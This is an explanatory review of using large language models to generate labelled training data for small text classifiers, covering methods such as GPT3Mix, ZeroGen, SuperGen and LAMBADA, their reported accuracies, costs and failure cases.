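# Language models as generators of labelled training data for text classifiers

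## What it means to generate labelled text

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of classes. Spam filters classify emails, chatbots classify customers' requests, and moderation systems detect insults. To build a classifier, engineers usually collect a few thousand texts, pay people to label each one with its class, and train a model on the labelled texts. Labelling is slow and expensive, and for some classes, such as fraud or a rare disease, the texts themselves are hard to find. Large language models can also produce labelled texts. They continue whatever text they receive, so a suitable instruction, or prompt, will make one write a film review of a chosen class. A much smaller model, the classifier, can then learn from thousands of reviews written by the large model, the generator.

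### From text to class

The standard test task is classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews come mostly from two collections. IMDb has 25,000 labelled training reviews of a couple of hundred words each, and SST-2 has single sentences and phrases from the website Rotten Tomatoes.

*Do Not Have Enough Data?* (Anaby-Tavor, Carmeli and colleagues, 2019) states the classification problem formally. An unknown function *f* assigns every possible text its correct class. Training uses *n* pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), where *y*ᵢ = *f*(*x*ᵢ), to produce a classifier *h* that should also match *f* on other texts. The assumption that *y*ᵢ = *f*(*x*ᵢ) may fail when the data is generated.

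The usual small model is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Its base version has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It first learns to predict hidden words in 3.3 billion words of text from books and Wikipedia. Turning it into a classifier requires one more layer, which converts BERT's internal summary of a text, a list of 768 numbers, into a score for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For two classes, the new layer needs 1,536 weights. Training on labelled examples then adjusts all the weights, old and new, a little with each batch. This second stage, called fine-tuning, takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. Fine-tuning on SST-2's 67,000 examples brought BERT to 93.5% accuracy on the test sentences.

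What drives the shifting is a loss, a number that training tries to make small. For classification it is nearly always the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_{ik}\,\log p_{ik}$$

Here *N* is the number of training texts, *K* is the number of classes, *p*ᵢₖ is the probability the classifier assigns to class *k* for text *i*, and *q*ᵢₖ is the probability of class *k* in that text's label.

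A hard label gives all the probability to one class, so a positive review has the label (1, 0). Only one term of the inner sum is then nonzero, and the loss for that text is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the labelled class. The loss is about 0.11 if this probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Raising this probability always lowers the loss, even when the label is wrong.

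A soft label spreads the probability across the classes, as in (0.7, 0.3) for a lukewarm review. The loss is now lowest, at about 0.61, when the classifier also predicts 0.7, and it rises to 1.39 if the classifier predicts 0.99. Soft labels can come from the generator's own predictions. Given the review followed by the word "Sentiment:", the generator assigns probabilities to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, dividing each by their sum gives the label (0.75, 0.25). Training on such labels is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs.

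Accuracy is the plainest measure of the result. It is the share of held-out texts, ones that played no part in training, on which the classifier's answer matches the true label:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{\hat n}\sum_{i=1}^{\hat n}\delta\big(h(\hat x_i),\,\hat y_i\big)$$

where δ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the hats mark the *n̂* test texts and their labels. When the training data are synthetic, the test texts still have to be real ones with human labels. A test on more synthetic reviews would only measure how well the classifier had picked up the generator's idea of a review.

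In *ZeroGen*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022) followed this rule of training on synthetic data and testing on real data. They trained DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with 66 million parameters, on 200,000 synthetic examples from GPT-2 XL. They also used part of the synthetic data to choose which trained version to keep, so they used no real reviews before the final test. The model classified 84.28% of real IMDb reviews correctly, compared with 87.24% when it was trained on the 25,000 human-labelled reviews.

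### Three ways to write a film review

Take one real SST-2 phrase, "a feast for the eyes", with the label positive. Such a human-labelled text is a seed example. In paraphrase augmentation the generator rewords it, and the new text keeps the old label:

> Reword this film review without changing its opinion: "a feast for the eyes".

Rewording a labelled example usually leaves its label correct, since it seldom turns praise into criticism, but the new text stays close to the original.

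Few-shot generation uses the seed as a model to imitate. The generator sees a handful of real examples and writes new reviews of a stated class:

> Write 20 short film reviews with positive sentiment. Here is one: "a feast for the eyes".

Zero-shot generation does without real examples and works from a description of the task or class alone. Ye and colleagues used this prompt, with the quotation mark left open so that the generator would fill in a review and close it:

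> The movie review in positive sentiment is: "

*Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023) makes the same distinction between the few-shot and zero-shot settings. *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of how the generated texts differ. For the positive class, GPT-3 wrote "Fantastic! Great performances, an incredible soundtrack, and a captivating plot" when it was given no examples. Given five examples, it wrote "a real crowd-pleaser", which is much closer to the clipped phrases in SST-2.

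Zero-shot generation also reverses the usual order of labelling. An annotator reads a text and then decides on its class, whereas Ye and colleagues drew a class at random, with equal chances for each, and then sampled a text to fit it. The label therefore records the class that was requested, which the text may not match. This is one source of label noise, meaning labels that do not fit their texts.

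### Labelling text that already exists

A generator can also supply only the labels. Someone who already has unlabelled real reviews can ask the large model to classify them, then train the small one on those labels. *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021) reports that models trained on GPT-3's labels could outperform GPT-3 itself. More recently, *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) trains an encoder of 150 million parameters on Mistral Large's judgments of how sensitive a text is.

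Ding and colleagues compared labelling with generating in late 2022. They used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, as the generator, with ten seed examples in the prompt, and BERT as the classifier. Each row below represents 3,000 SST-2-style training sentences.

| Texts | Labels | Accuracy on real test sentences | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| real | human | 88.47% | $221–300 |
| real | GPT-3 | 87.75% | $11.31 |
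| written by GPT-3 | GPT-3's instructions | 73.81% | $0.91 |

Generated text was by far the cheapest, but the classifier trained on it was about 14 points less accurate. Doubling the generated text to 6,000 sentences raised accuracy only to 76.55%. Labelling real text therefore seems better value when unlabelled text is available and there are few classes.

The same researchers found the reverse on FewRel, a task with 64 classes, each a relation between two things named in a sentence. For labelling, a single prompt had to explain all 64 relations to GPT-3, and BERT trained on the resulting labels scored below 0.2 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. For generation, GPT-3 could take one relation at a time. With five seed examples per relation, BERT trained on the generated sentences scored 67.71, compared with 84.95 for the same number of human-labelled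 sentences. The researchers labelled only 384 sentences with GPT-3, against 12,800 generated, because the long labelling prompts were so expensive. The comparison therefore holds for a roughly fixed budget and is weaker evidence about quality per sentence. Many projects also have no large collection of real text to label. Anaby-Tavor and colleagues mention developers of new chatbots who start with two to five examples per class, or none.

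### Why the generator does not simply do the classifying

In Ding and colleagues' film-review test, GPT-3 itself classified 95.77% of the sentences correctly, more than any BERT model trained on its output. The main advantage of a small classifier comes after training, when it may have to handle millions of texts.

Cost is the strongest part of that case. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, put the price of classifying a million IMDb reviews at $25 for BERT on rented processors, $843 for GPT-4o and $1,175 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at January 2026 rates. Newer models have since overtaken both large models, and prices change, but they would have to change a great deal to close a gap of more than thirtyfold. BERT scored about three F1 points lower than the large models on IMDb (93.4 against 96.1 and 96.5) but beat them on AG News, a set of news items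 in four topics (94.4 against 87.9 for GPT-4o and 91.4 for Claude, neither with examples in its prompt). However, BERT had learned from 25,000 human-labelled texts for IMDb and 120,000 for AG News, so these scores show what a small model can do with plenty of real data.

People often overestimate BERT's speed advantage over GPT-4o. On short SST-2 texts, BERT's median response time was 147 milliseconds, compared with 377 for GPT-4o. On long IMDb reviews, BERT was slower, taking 480 milliseconds on two ordinary processor cores, compared with 345 for GPT-4o.

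Privacy is another motive. A hospital or bank can run BERT on its own machines, without sending the texts it classifies elsewhere. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) adds that if the training texts are artificial, nobody can extract a real person's words from the finished classifier. This protection depends on how the texts are generated, because a generator that copies its seed examples would put private details into the training set. The survey notes that using artificial data for privacy requires special techniques to anonymise it.

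Yoo, Park and colleagues (2021), in *GPT3Mix*, also objected to classifying by prompt because a prompt holds only so many examples, whereas fine-tuning can use any number. Prompts can be far longer now than in 2021, so the limit matters less. But examples in a prompt add to the price of every classification, while a trained classifier needs them only during training. In Valdes Gonzalez's tests, adding a few examples to GPT-4o's prompt nearly doubled its length and raised the price of classifying a million IMDb reviews to $1,538, for almost no gain in accuracy.

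### Before prompting

Researchers were enlarging small training sets well before they could prompt a model for new texts. The simplest methods edit words. *EDA* (easy data augmentation; Wei and Zou, 2019) replaces words with synonyms, inserts a synonym at a random place, swaps two words, or deletes some. For example, "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life" becomes "A lamentable, superior human comedy played out on the backward road of life". Across five tasks, using networks with no pre-training beyond word vectors, the edits raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 real examples, and from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full training sets. The danger, as Bayer and colleagues point out, is that one stray "not" can reverse the meaning of a review.

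Back-translation translates a text into another language and back. Yu, Dohan and colleagues (2018), in *QANet*, used it to make training data for question answering, and Shleifer (2019), in *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation*, tried it on IMDb reviews. Translation through Spanish produced the serviceable "A sad human comedy that develops in the secondary roads of life", but translation through Bengali produced "A sad man played the street behind comedy life." Still, a pre-trained model scored 80.6% with 50 real reviews and 500 back-translated ones, 8.1 points more than with the 50 alone. There was no gain when all 25,000 real reviews were used, and Wei and Zou's word edits gave this model no gain at any training-set size. Bayer and colleagues cite a likely explanation, which is that a pre-trained model already handles small changes of wording and so benefits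 only from texts with new linguistic patterns.

Whole new sentences are one way to get such patterns, and Anaby-Tavor and colleagues produced them with GPT-2. Their method, LAMBADA, has four steps:

1. Train a first classifier on the few real examples.
2. Fine-tune GPT-2 on the same examples, each written as its label, a separator and then the text, so that it learns to continue a label with a fitting sentence.
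3. Generate ten times as many sentences per class as needed.
4. Drop every sentence that the first classifier assigns to a different class, and of the rest keep those on which it is most confident.

With five real examples per class, adding LAMBADA's generated sentences raised BERT's accuracy from 53.3% to 75.7% on ATIS, a set of airline enquiries in 17 classes, and by 4.0 and 1.4 points on two other datasets. Most ATIS enquiries are about flights, and Anaby-Tavor and colleagues attribute the large gain there to the extra sentences for rare classes. Welsh and Edwards (2023), in *Text Generation for Dataset Augmentation in Security Classification Tasks*, object that only LAMBADA's sentences were filtered, not those of rival methods such as word edits, so the filter may account for some of LAMBADA's lead. GPT-3 later made the fine-tuning step unnecessary, because a few examples in the prompt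 could replace it.

### What researchers disagree about

Researchers disagree about how far generated text can replace real data. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3 70B write texts in 11 languages from ten real examples at a time. Averaged over the tasks, small models needed as few as 50 of these texts to beat Llama itself, although the fine-tuned ones did not beat it on sentiment. As the sets grew, the synthetic texts soon became less useful than human-labelled ones. Mixing the two may be sensible, since in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) a training set of fixed size gave the best results when 20–30% of its texts were real and the rest synthetic.

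There is also disagreement over what soft labels add. If a generator gives a review 0.75 because the review really is lukewarm, the classifier learns something that a hard label would hide. But the 0.75 may instead reflect the generator's own quirks, which the classifier would then learn.

The third concerns whether wrong labels do more harm than texts unlike those the classifier will meet in use. *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) identifies noisy examples as the problem, because classifiers trained on ZeroGen's data got rapidly worse after several passes through it. Ye and colleagues' results for film reviews suggest the opposite. When GPT-2 always generated the most likely next word, a checking model judged 99.7% of the labels correct, but the texts were repetitive and DistilBERT reached only 74.4% accuracy on IMDb. When each word was instead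 sampled from the forty most likely, the share of labels judged correct fell to 84.9% and DistilBERT's accuracy rose to 83.7%. On two question-answering datasets, however, sampling from the five most likely words worked better than sampling from forty.

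## The case for generating from a few real examples

Ten labelled texts are usually too few to train a classifier, but they may be enough to show a large language model what to write. The model has already learned from vast amounts of text, including reviews and complaints, but that training cannot teach it the details of a particular task, such as how long the texts are, how formal they are, and how the labellers distinguished the classes. A few seed examples in the prompt supply some of these details, and the model can then generate as many more texts as the classifier needs. If this works, people need to label only a handful of texts instead of hundreds.

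### How GPT3Mix makes an example

Yoo and colleagues built GPT3Mix around this idea in 2021. They named it after mixup, which makes extra training images by blending two existing ones. Sentences are harder to blend. Averaging a network's internal representations of two sentences can produce new sentences so noisy that they do more harm than good. GPT3Mix instead shows the generator two real examples and has it write a third.

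Each synthetic example starts with a random draw of *k* seed examples from the real training set, usually two. The draw ignores their labels, so the two may agree or differ. A template then turns them into a prompt. It needs the type of text ("movie review"), the type of label ("sentiment") and a word for each class ("positive" and "negative"). For two phrases from SST-2, the prompt looks roughly like this:

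> Each item in the following list contains a movie review and its sentiment.
>
> Movie review: Laughably, irredeemably awful. (Sentiment: Negative)
>
> Movie review: Well-made but mush-hearted. (Sentiment: Positive)
>
> Movie review:

Yoo and colleagues gave GPT-3 a list of real labelled examples, and it continued the list with "Groundbreaking, disturbing." followed by a sentiment in brackets. Because the output follows the pattern of the list, a simple program can separate the text from the label. The label comes last so that the generator can predict it from the finished text, whereas Ye and colleagues' ZeroGen fixed the label first. Yoo and colleagues kept the probabilities of the label words as a soft label, here 75% positive, which worked better than a hard label. They generated ten synthetic examples for every real one, then trained BERT or DistilBERT on the real and synthetic examples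 together.

The seed examples affect both the form and the sentiment of the generated text. Two short phrases produced another short phrase. Two negative reviews, one of them long, produced "Excessively talky, occasionally absurd and much too long, Munich is a fascinating mess", with a 79% probability on the negative label.

### Results with very little data

To simulate a shortage of labels, Yoo and colleagues kept only 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of each training set, with equal numbers from each class, and repeated every experiment on several random subsets. CoLA, the collection of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences that Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, has 8,551 training sentences, so its 0.1% subset has about nine. RT20, a set of reviews of recent films, has 1,500 training reviews, so its 1% subset has only 15.

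The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent, first with the real examples alone and then with synthetic ones added. The generator was davinci, the largest version of GPT-3.

| Dataset | Task | 0.1% of real data | 0.3% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment of film reviews | 57.1 → 78.0 | 65.6 → 84.9 | 82.0 → 87.7 |
| CR | sentiment of product reviews | 59.0 → 70.0 | 63.5 → 80.8 | 75.8 → 84.7 |
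| MPQA | positive or negative opinion | 65.0 → 77.9 | 71.3 → 84.7 | 83.0 → 86.8 |
| RT20 | sentiment of recent film reviews | 50.9 → 57.1 | 51.4 → 65.0 | 57.9 → 75.4 |
| SUBJ | subjective or objective sentence | 84.1 → 85.4 | 89.3 → 87.5 | 91.8 → 90.6 |
| TREC6 | type of question, six classes | 32.1 → 47.7 | 40.7 → 57.8 | 67.0 → 60.5 |
| CoLA | acceptable or unacceptable sentence | 60.7 → 68.6 | 65.5 → 68.7 | 70.9 → 68.5 |
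| Average | | 58.4 → 69.2 | 63.9 → 75.6 | 75.5 → 79.2 |

The average gain is more than ten points at the two smallest sizes, where word edits and back-translation never added more than one point. At 1%, the average gain shrinks to 3.7 points. All four sentiment datasets still gained between 3.8 and 17.5 points, but the other three lost accuracy.

The evidence for sentiment is strong. Adding synthetic text to 1% of SST-2 also reduced the standard deviation between runs from 2.8 points to 0.6, so a developer with only one small sample would be less likely to get a poor result from an unlucky sample. BERT-large, which has 335 million parameters, did better still. Its accuracy on the same 1% rose from 87.8% to 90.8%, slightly above the base version's 90.3% with all the real data. But most of that result came from using a larger network, which already scored 87.8% without any synthetic text.

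Yoo and colleagues also tested the method on the full SST-2 dataset, with one synthetic example for each real one. DistilBERT's accuracy barely changed, from 90.28% to 90.70%, while BERT's rose from 90.33% to 93.25%. I would not put much weight on BERT's gain, since 90.33% is a low baseline for that model.

Devlin and colleagues had reached 93.5% in 2018 without synthetic text. Much of the gain from synthetic text may therefore only make up for a weak starting point, although the two teams may not have used the same training and test sentences.

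### How many seeds, and how large a generator

Yoo and colleagues varied *k*, the number of real examples in each prompt, on SST-2, with DistilBERT as the classifier and curie, the second-largest GPT-3 model, as the generator. With 0.1% of the real data, accuracy was 65.5% with one example per prompt, 71.2% with two, 74.6% with four and 72.0% with eight. Mixing examples seems to help when real data is scarcest, because a generator given only one example can do little except vary it. The differences between two, four and eight examples are no larger than the spread between runs. With 1% of the data, one example per prompt was slightly better than the other settings, at 85.2% against about 84.3%.

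Generator size had a modest effect. GPT-3 came in four sizes, reportedly from 2.7 to 175 billion parameters. When trained on 1% of SST-2 plus five synthetic examples per real one, DistilBERT reached 81.6% accuracy with the smallest generator and 84.3% with the largest, compared with about 78% on real data alone. With GPT-neo, an open model of 1.3 billion parameters, it reached 82.6% using the usual ten synthetic examples per real one.

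Weak generators can lower accuracy, though. GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, raised accuracy from 56.6% to 64.1% at the smallest data size but lowered it from 79.2% to 76.1% at 1%. The table above shows the same pattern for TREC6 and SUBJ, with gains at smaller data sizes and losses at larger ones. Synthetic examples help as long as the classifier can learn more from them than from the real ones, and a few dozen more real examples can be enough to turn the gain into a loss.

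### Could GPT-3 have remembered the reviews?

SST-2's reviews have been on the web for years, and GPT-3 was trained on web pages, so it might have reproduced reviews from the test set with their labels. In that case, the gains would not be evidence about new tasks. To check, Yoo and colleagues built RT20, a set of 1,100 positive and 1,100 negative reviews of 62 films released in 2020 or later, after GPT-3's training data was collected.

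The gain at 1% was the largest, from 57.9% to 75.4%. With 400 test reviews, chance could explain a few points of that gain, but not 17. GPT-3 also invented films to fill gaps in its information. One synthetic review compares a robot film with "plato's ashes", which does not exist. RT20 rules out copied test reviews as the main explanation. But GPT-3 had learned from many older reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, so the test doesn't show that the gain would hold for kinds of text that are rare on the web.

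### Where GPT3Mix failed

The clearest failure is on TREC6, whose six classes are types of answer, such as a person, a place or a number. With 1% of the real questions, adding synthetic ones cut BERT's accuracy from 67.0% to 60.5% and DistilBERT's from 66.9% to 57.4%. The number of classes may be part of the reason, because a prompt with two seeds covers at most two of the six, and the generator has to label many questions without an example of their class.

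*Fabricator* (2023), which presents a toolkit for generating labelled data, provides some support for using real examples. A classifier trained on 500 synthetic TREC questions reached only 30.2% accuracy when the generator had no real examples, and 54.8% when at least four per class were available. The higher figure is still poor, since BERT scored 67% on the same task with 1% of the real training questions.

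GPT3Mix did worse on CoLA than its accuracy suggests. BERT scored 68.6%, 68.7% and 68.5% at the three data sizes, and DistilBERT's scores were nearly identical. Accuracy that stays the same when the training set grows tenfold suggests that the classifier gives every sentence the same label. The share of acceptable sentences in CoLA supports this explanation. It is 70.5% overall, according to Warstadt and colleagues, but varies between parts of the collection. In a tutorial on fine-tuning BERT, McCormick (2019) counted 354 acceptable sentences out of 516 in the development set drawn from sources absent from the training data, so a classifier that labelled every sentence acceptable would score 68.60% on that set.

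Yoo and colleagues do not name the set they tested on, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A classifier that always answered "acceptable" would get exactly this score. The apparent gain of 7.9 points at 0.1% is therefore not evidence that the classifier learned anything about grammar. BERT trained on 1% of the real sentences and no synthetic ones scored higher, at 70.9%. Warstadt and colleagues had warned that accuracy favours classifiers biased towards the larger class. They instead used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero on average when a classifier's answers are unrelated to the correct labels.

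A likely cause is that language models learn to write acceptable sentences. CoLA's unacceptable ones, such as "many evidence was provided", come from linguists' examples and seldom occur in ordinary writing. If GPT-3 wrote mostly acceptable sentences, or labelled most of them acceptable, BERT would learn to label most sentences acceptable too. CoLA does not account for the overall result, since excluding it raises the average gain at 0.1% only slightly, from 10.8 points to 11.3.

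Prompt wording is another weak point. When the label in the CoLA prompt was named "linguistic acceptability" instead of "grammar", accuracy at 0.1% dropped to 38.8%, which is worse than random guessing. On SST-2, accuracy was 71.2% with a tailored prompt and 60.1% with a generic one that used the words "text" and "label".

Yoo and colleagues tried several wordings of the prompt and kept the one that scored best on a validation set, a separate batch of human-labelled texts. They describe shrinking only the training set. At the 1% level, RT20 has 15 training reviews but 300 validation reviews. Someone with only 15 labelled reviews could not choose a prompt this way. Yoo and colleagues also used the validation set to decide when to stop training, but that helped the classifiers trained without synthetic data too.

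### Small models against their generator

GPT3Mix shows that synthetic examples can improve on a few real ones. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues set a harder test by asking whether small models trained on synthetic text could outperform the model that generated it. Their generator was Llama-3 70B, a 2024 model that follows instructions far better than GPT-3.

They used three tasks in all 11 languages: sentiment (two classes), the topic of a sentence (seven), and intent (ten), which is what a user wants from a voice assistant, such as a weather report or a recipe. A fourth task, sarcasm, was in English only. The languages ranged from English and German through Thai and Swahili to Welsh and Telugu, which have much less training text.

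For each class, the generation prompt contained ten real examples and an explanation of the class, written by a language model from human examples. The researchers then used Llama to filter out unsuitable texts it had generated, such as those in the wrong language, and checked a sample by hand. They removed duplicates and kept generating until they had 200 texts per class, or 100 for sarcasm.

The main classifier was XLM-RoBERTa Large, a multilingual relative of BERT, fine-tuned on the synthetic texts alone. Three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters also received synthetic examples, either in the prompt or through further training. Each experiment ran 20 times with different random samples.

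When trained on all the synthetic texts, the small models beat Llama-3 70B by about ten percentage points on average over the first three tasks. Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa was 13 points ahead in the languages with the least training text and 5 to 6 points ahead in English and German. A full experiment with XLM-RoBERTa took about ten minutes of processor time, including training, compared with 15 hours for classifying with Llama, although these figures exclude generating the texts.

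The results behind the average again differed widely between tasks. On intent classification, small models led by up to 40 points in the low-resource languages and up to 30 in English and German. On topic classification, they led by at most 5 points, and had no lead in English and German. On sentiment classification, fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa approached Llama's accuracy in the low-resource languages only after training on all 400 texts, and stayed 5 points behind in English and German. GPT-3 likewise kept its lead over BERT in Ding and colleagues' film-review test.

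Whether the fine-tuned classifier beats Llama does not depend on language alone. On sarcasm detection, a less common task, it beat Llama by 12 points on F1 even in English. But adding more synthetic texts brought no noticeable improvement, and human-labelled texts gave up to 4 points more.

Averaged over the tasks, XLM-RoBERTa learned roughly as much from up to about 100 synthetic texts as from the same number of human-labelled ones. With 400 texts, the human-labelled ones were ahead by up to 10 points in the low- and medium-resource languages and up to 5 in English and German. Pecher and colleagues attribute this gap to a lack of variety in the synthetic texts, but they had not asked the generator for varied texts. Training on synthetic texts also produced more runs that ended below random guessing.

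### An uneven comparison

The small models trained on Llama-3 70B's data benefited from human labels that Llama lacked as a classifier, so their ten-point lead does not quite mean that Llama is a worse classifier. Pecher and colleagues had Llama classify zero-shot, with a prompt that listed the class names but gave no examples or explanations. When Llama generated training data, its prompt included ten real examples of the class and an explanation of what the class covered.

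This matters most for intent, where the small models' lead over Llama was largest. Names such as "datetime convert" and "calendar remove" don't make clear which requests belong to them, and examples remove much of the doubt. The classification prompt also asked Llama for the "topic" of the sentence, though the options were intents. Small models overtook Llama on intent with as few as ten synthetic texts in total. A network can learn little about ten classes from ten texts, so such an early lead suggests that Llama scored poorly.

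Llama-3.1 8B, with synthetic examples in its prompt and no further training, beat the 70B generator by 15 points in the low-resource languages. It usually did best with only two examples per class. If two examples helped the smaller model that much, they would probably have helped the larger one too. Pecher and colleagues did not test this, so it is unknown how far the small models would lead a well-prompted generator.

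However, examples in the prompt do not reliably help. Balkus and Yan (2022), in *Improving Short Text Classification With Augmented Data Using GPT-3*, found that GPT-3's accuracy with five to ten examples depended heavily on which ones they chose. In Valdes Gonzalez's tests on film reviews, examples hardly helped GPT-4o. But the labels "positive" and "negative" need little explanation, and sentiment is also the task on which Llama kept its lead without examples.

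Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much the seeds contribute to the synthetic texts themselves, on the same 11 languages and three main tasks. They used four generators, from Gemma-3 4B to Llama-3 70B, and trained XLM-RoBERTa on 100 synthetic texts per class. Adding ten real examples per class to a prompt that already described the class raised the average F1 score from 82.5 to 87.2 on intent, from 69.6 to 72.1 on topic and from 64.4 to 68.8 on sentiment. Training on the same number of real texts instead gave 92.8, 84.0 and 78.3.

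So the seeds improved results by two to five points. The prompts without seeds still relied on human labels, because the class descriptions came from ten English examples per class. Generator size again made little difference. With the best prompts, classifiers trained on data from Llama-3 70B scored an average of 5.6 points below those trained on real data, compared with 6.8 points below for Llama-3 8B.

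Ten examples for each of ten intents make 100 human-labelled texts, which may be enough to train a classifier directly. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) found that small models needed about 100 labelled texts on average to match large ones across eight tasks. They needed two to three times as many after accounting for variation between runs, and considerably more for binary tasks. For intent, the useful comparison would therefore be between a classifier trained on the 100 seeds alone and one trained on both the seeds and the synthetic texts, as in GPT3Mix. Generation is more likely to be needed for sentiment, which has only 20 seeds, even though the result did not beat Llama.

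### How a classifier can outperform its teacher

Unequal information explains some of the small models' lead, but even without extra information, a classifier can outperform the model that generated its training data. One reason is that writing an example is often easier than judging one. A generator asked for a weather request can write a typical one without deciding whether a borderline sentence belongs under weather or travel, so the classifier learns from clear cases. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reports a related pattern: models often outperformed humans at producing text and images but did worse than humans at choosing between answers or answering questions about the output. Because this finding compares models with people, it supports the explanation only indirectly.

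The other reason is that training can average out mistakes. Suppose ten positive reviews are so alike that the classifier cannot tell them apart, and the teacher has labelled two of them negative. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the classifier gives each review a probability of 0.8 for positive, and it then classifies all ten correctly despite the teacher's 20% error rate. If the teacher had mislabelled seven of the ten, the classifier would get them all wrong.

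Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem. Take the texts of one true class, and let α be the share that the teacher mislabels. Let *e* be the share on which the trained classifier disagrees with the teacher. The remaining quantity, *c*, measures how closely the wrongly labelled texts resemble the correctly labelled ones. If *c* is 0.8, then any sizeable group of correctly labelled texts, say half of them, has at least 0.8 × 50% = 40% of the wrongly labelled texts among its paraphrases. For a classifier that always gives a text and its paraphrases the same answer, and that fits the teacher's labels well enough, the theorem states:

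$$\text{classifier's error} \le e + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

When *c* = 0, the limit reduces to *e* + α, which allows the pupil to be worse than the teacher. As *c* grows, the limit can drop below α, because a classifier that labels paraphrases consistently and gets the correctly labelled texts right must also get their mislabelled paraphrases right, despite the teacher's labels. The full theorem adds a term for texts on which the classifier is inconsistent.

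Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb with a very crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pre-trained network that represents texts by meaning.

| True class | Teacher's error (α) | Disagreement (*e*) | *c* | Limit from the formula above | Pupil's actual error |
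|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| positive | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The student made less than half as many mistakes as the teacher on negative reviews, but slightly more on positive ones. The teacher had mislabelled a third of the positive reviews, and fewer of those mistakes had correctly labelled neighbours to outweigh them.

The type of pupil also matters. A classifier that only counts words can copy this teacher perfectly, mistakes included, by giving all its weight to "incredible" and "horrible". A pre-trained network tends to correct the mistakes because it can't as easily separate the mislabelled reviews from others with the same meaning.

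In this experiment the reviews were real and only the labels came from the teacher, whereas a generator also writes the texts. If it never writes a certain kind of positive review, or always mislabels that kind, the training set has no similar reviews with correct labels from which the classifier could learn to correct the error.

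## The case for generating from class names alone

GPT3Mix and its successors still need a few labelled texts in the prompt. In 2022 two research groups, working at the same time, argued that a generator doesn't need these examples. A language model trained on thousands of enthusiastic and hostile film reviews should be able to write either kind on request, so a developer would need only the names of the classes and a sensible way to phrase them. Ye and colleagues presented ZeroGen. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2022) presented SuperGen in *Generating Training Data with Language Models* and tested it on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests.

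### How SuperGen writes its examples

SuperGen usually generated text with CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model trained on texts marked with codes for their source or type. For film reviews, the prompt was CTRL's code for reviews followed by "Rating: 5.0" for the positive class or "Rating: 1.0" for the negative one. Meng and colleagues also fixed the opening words, such as "The film", to keep the text on topic. After "Rating: 1.0", CTRL wrote, for example, "The film was a total waste of time."

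Five of the seven tasks concern a pair of texts. In the largest, MNLI, the classifier has to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Meng and colleagues took the first sentence from Wikipedia and let CTRL write the second after a linking phrase that suited the relation. One Wikipedia sentence gave the start of a station's construction as 2016 and its expected opening as mid-2020:

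| Label | Prompt | CTRL's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | [sentence] In other words, | "the station was to open in 2020" |
| neutral | [sentence] Furthermore, | a new bus terminal is expected at the station |
| contradiction | There is a rumor that [sentence] However, the truth is: | construction started in 2017 |

For entailment, Meng and colleagues raised the probability of words from the first sentence, because a restatement should share words with the original. For every label, they lowered the probability of words already used in the second sentence.

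CoLA, the collection of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, needed a different trick, and Meng and colleagues found it in the sampling temperature τ. A generator gives every possible next word *v* a score *s*ᵥ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v)=\frac{\exp(s_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(s_u/\tau)}$$

If two words have scores of 2 and 1, the first is about 22,000 times as likely as the second at a temperature of τ = 0.1, but only 1.1 times as likely at τ = 10. A low temperature therefore produces predictable, grammatical sentences. At a high temperature, CTRL picked each word almost at random from the ten most likely, and the sentences soon became incoherent. They are a crude substitute for CoLA's unacceptable sentences, many of which contain a single subtle mistake.

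### Why a likely text can have the wrong label

For SST-2 and MNLI, CTRL wrote 25,000 texts per class. Meng and colleagues trained on only 6,000 in total, roughly the best tenth. They ranked the texts by their average log-probability:

$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(x_i \mid w_y,\,x_{<i}\big)$$

Here *w*ᵧ is the prompt for class *y*, and each term is the generator's log-probability of word *x*ᵢ given the prompt and the words before it. Averaging keeps short texts from ranking higher merely because they are short. For CoLA, the highest-ranked sentences became the acceptable examples and the lowest-ranked became the unacceptable ones.

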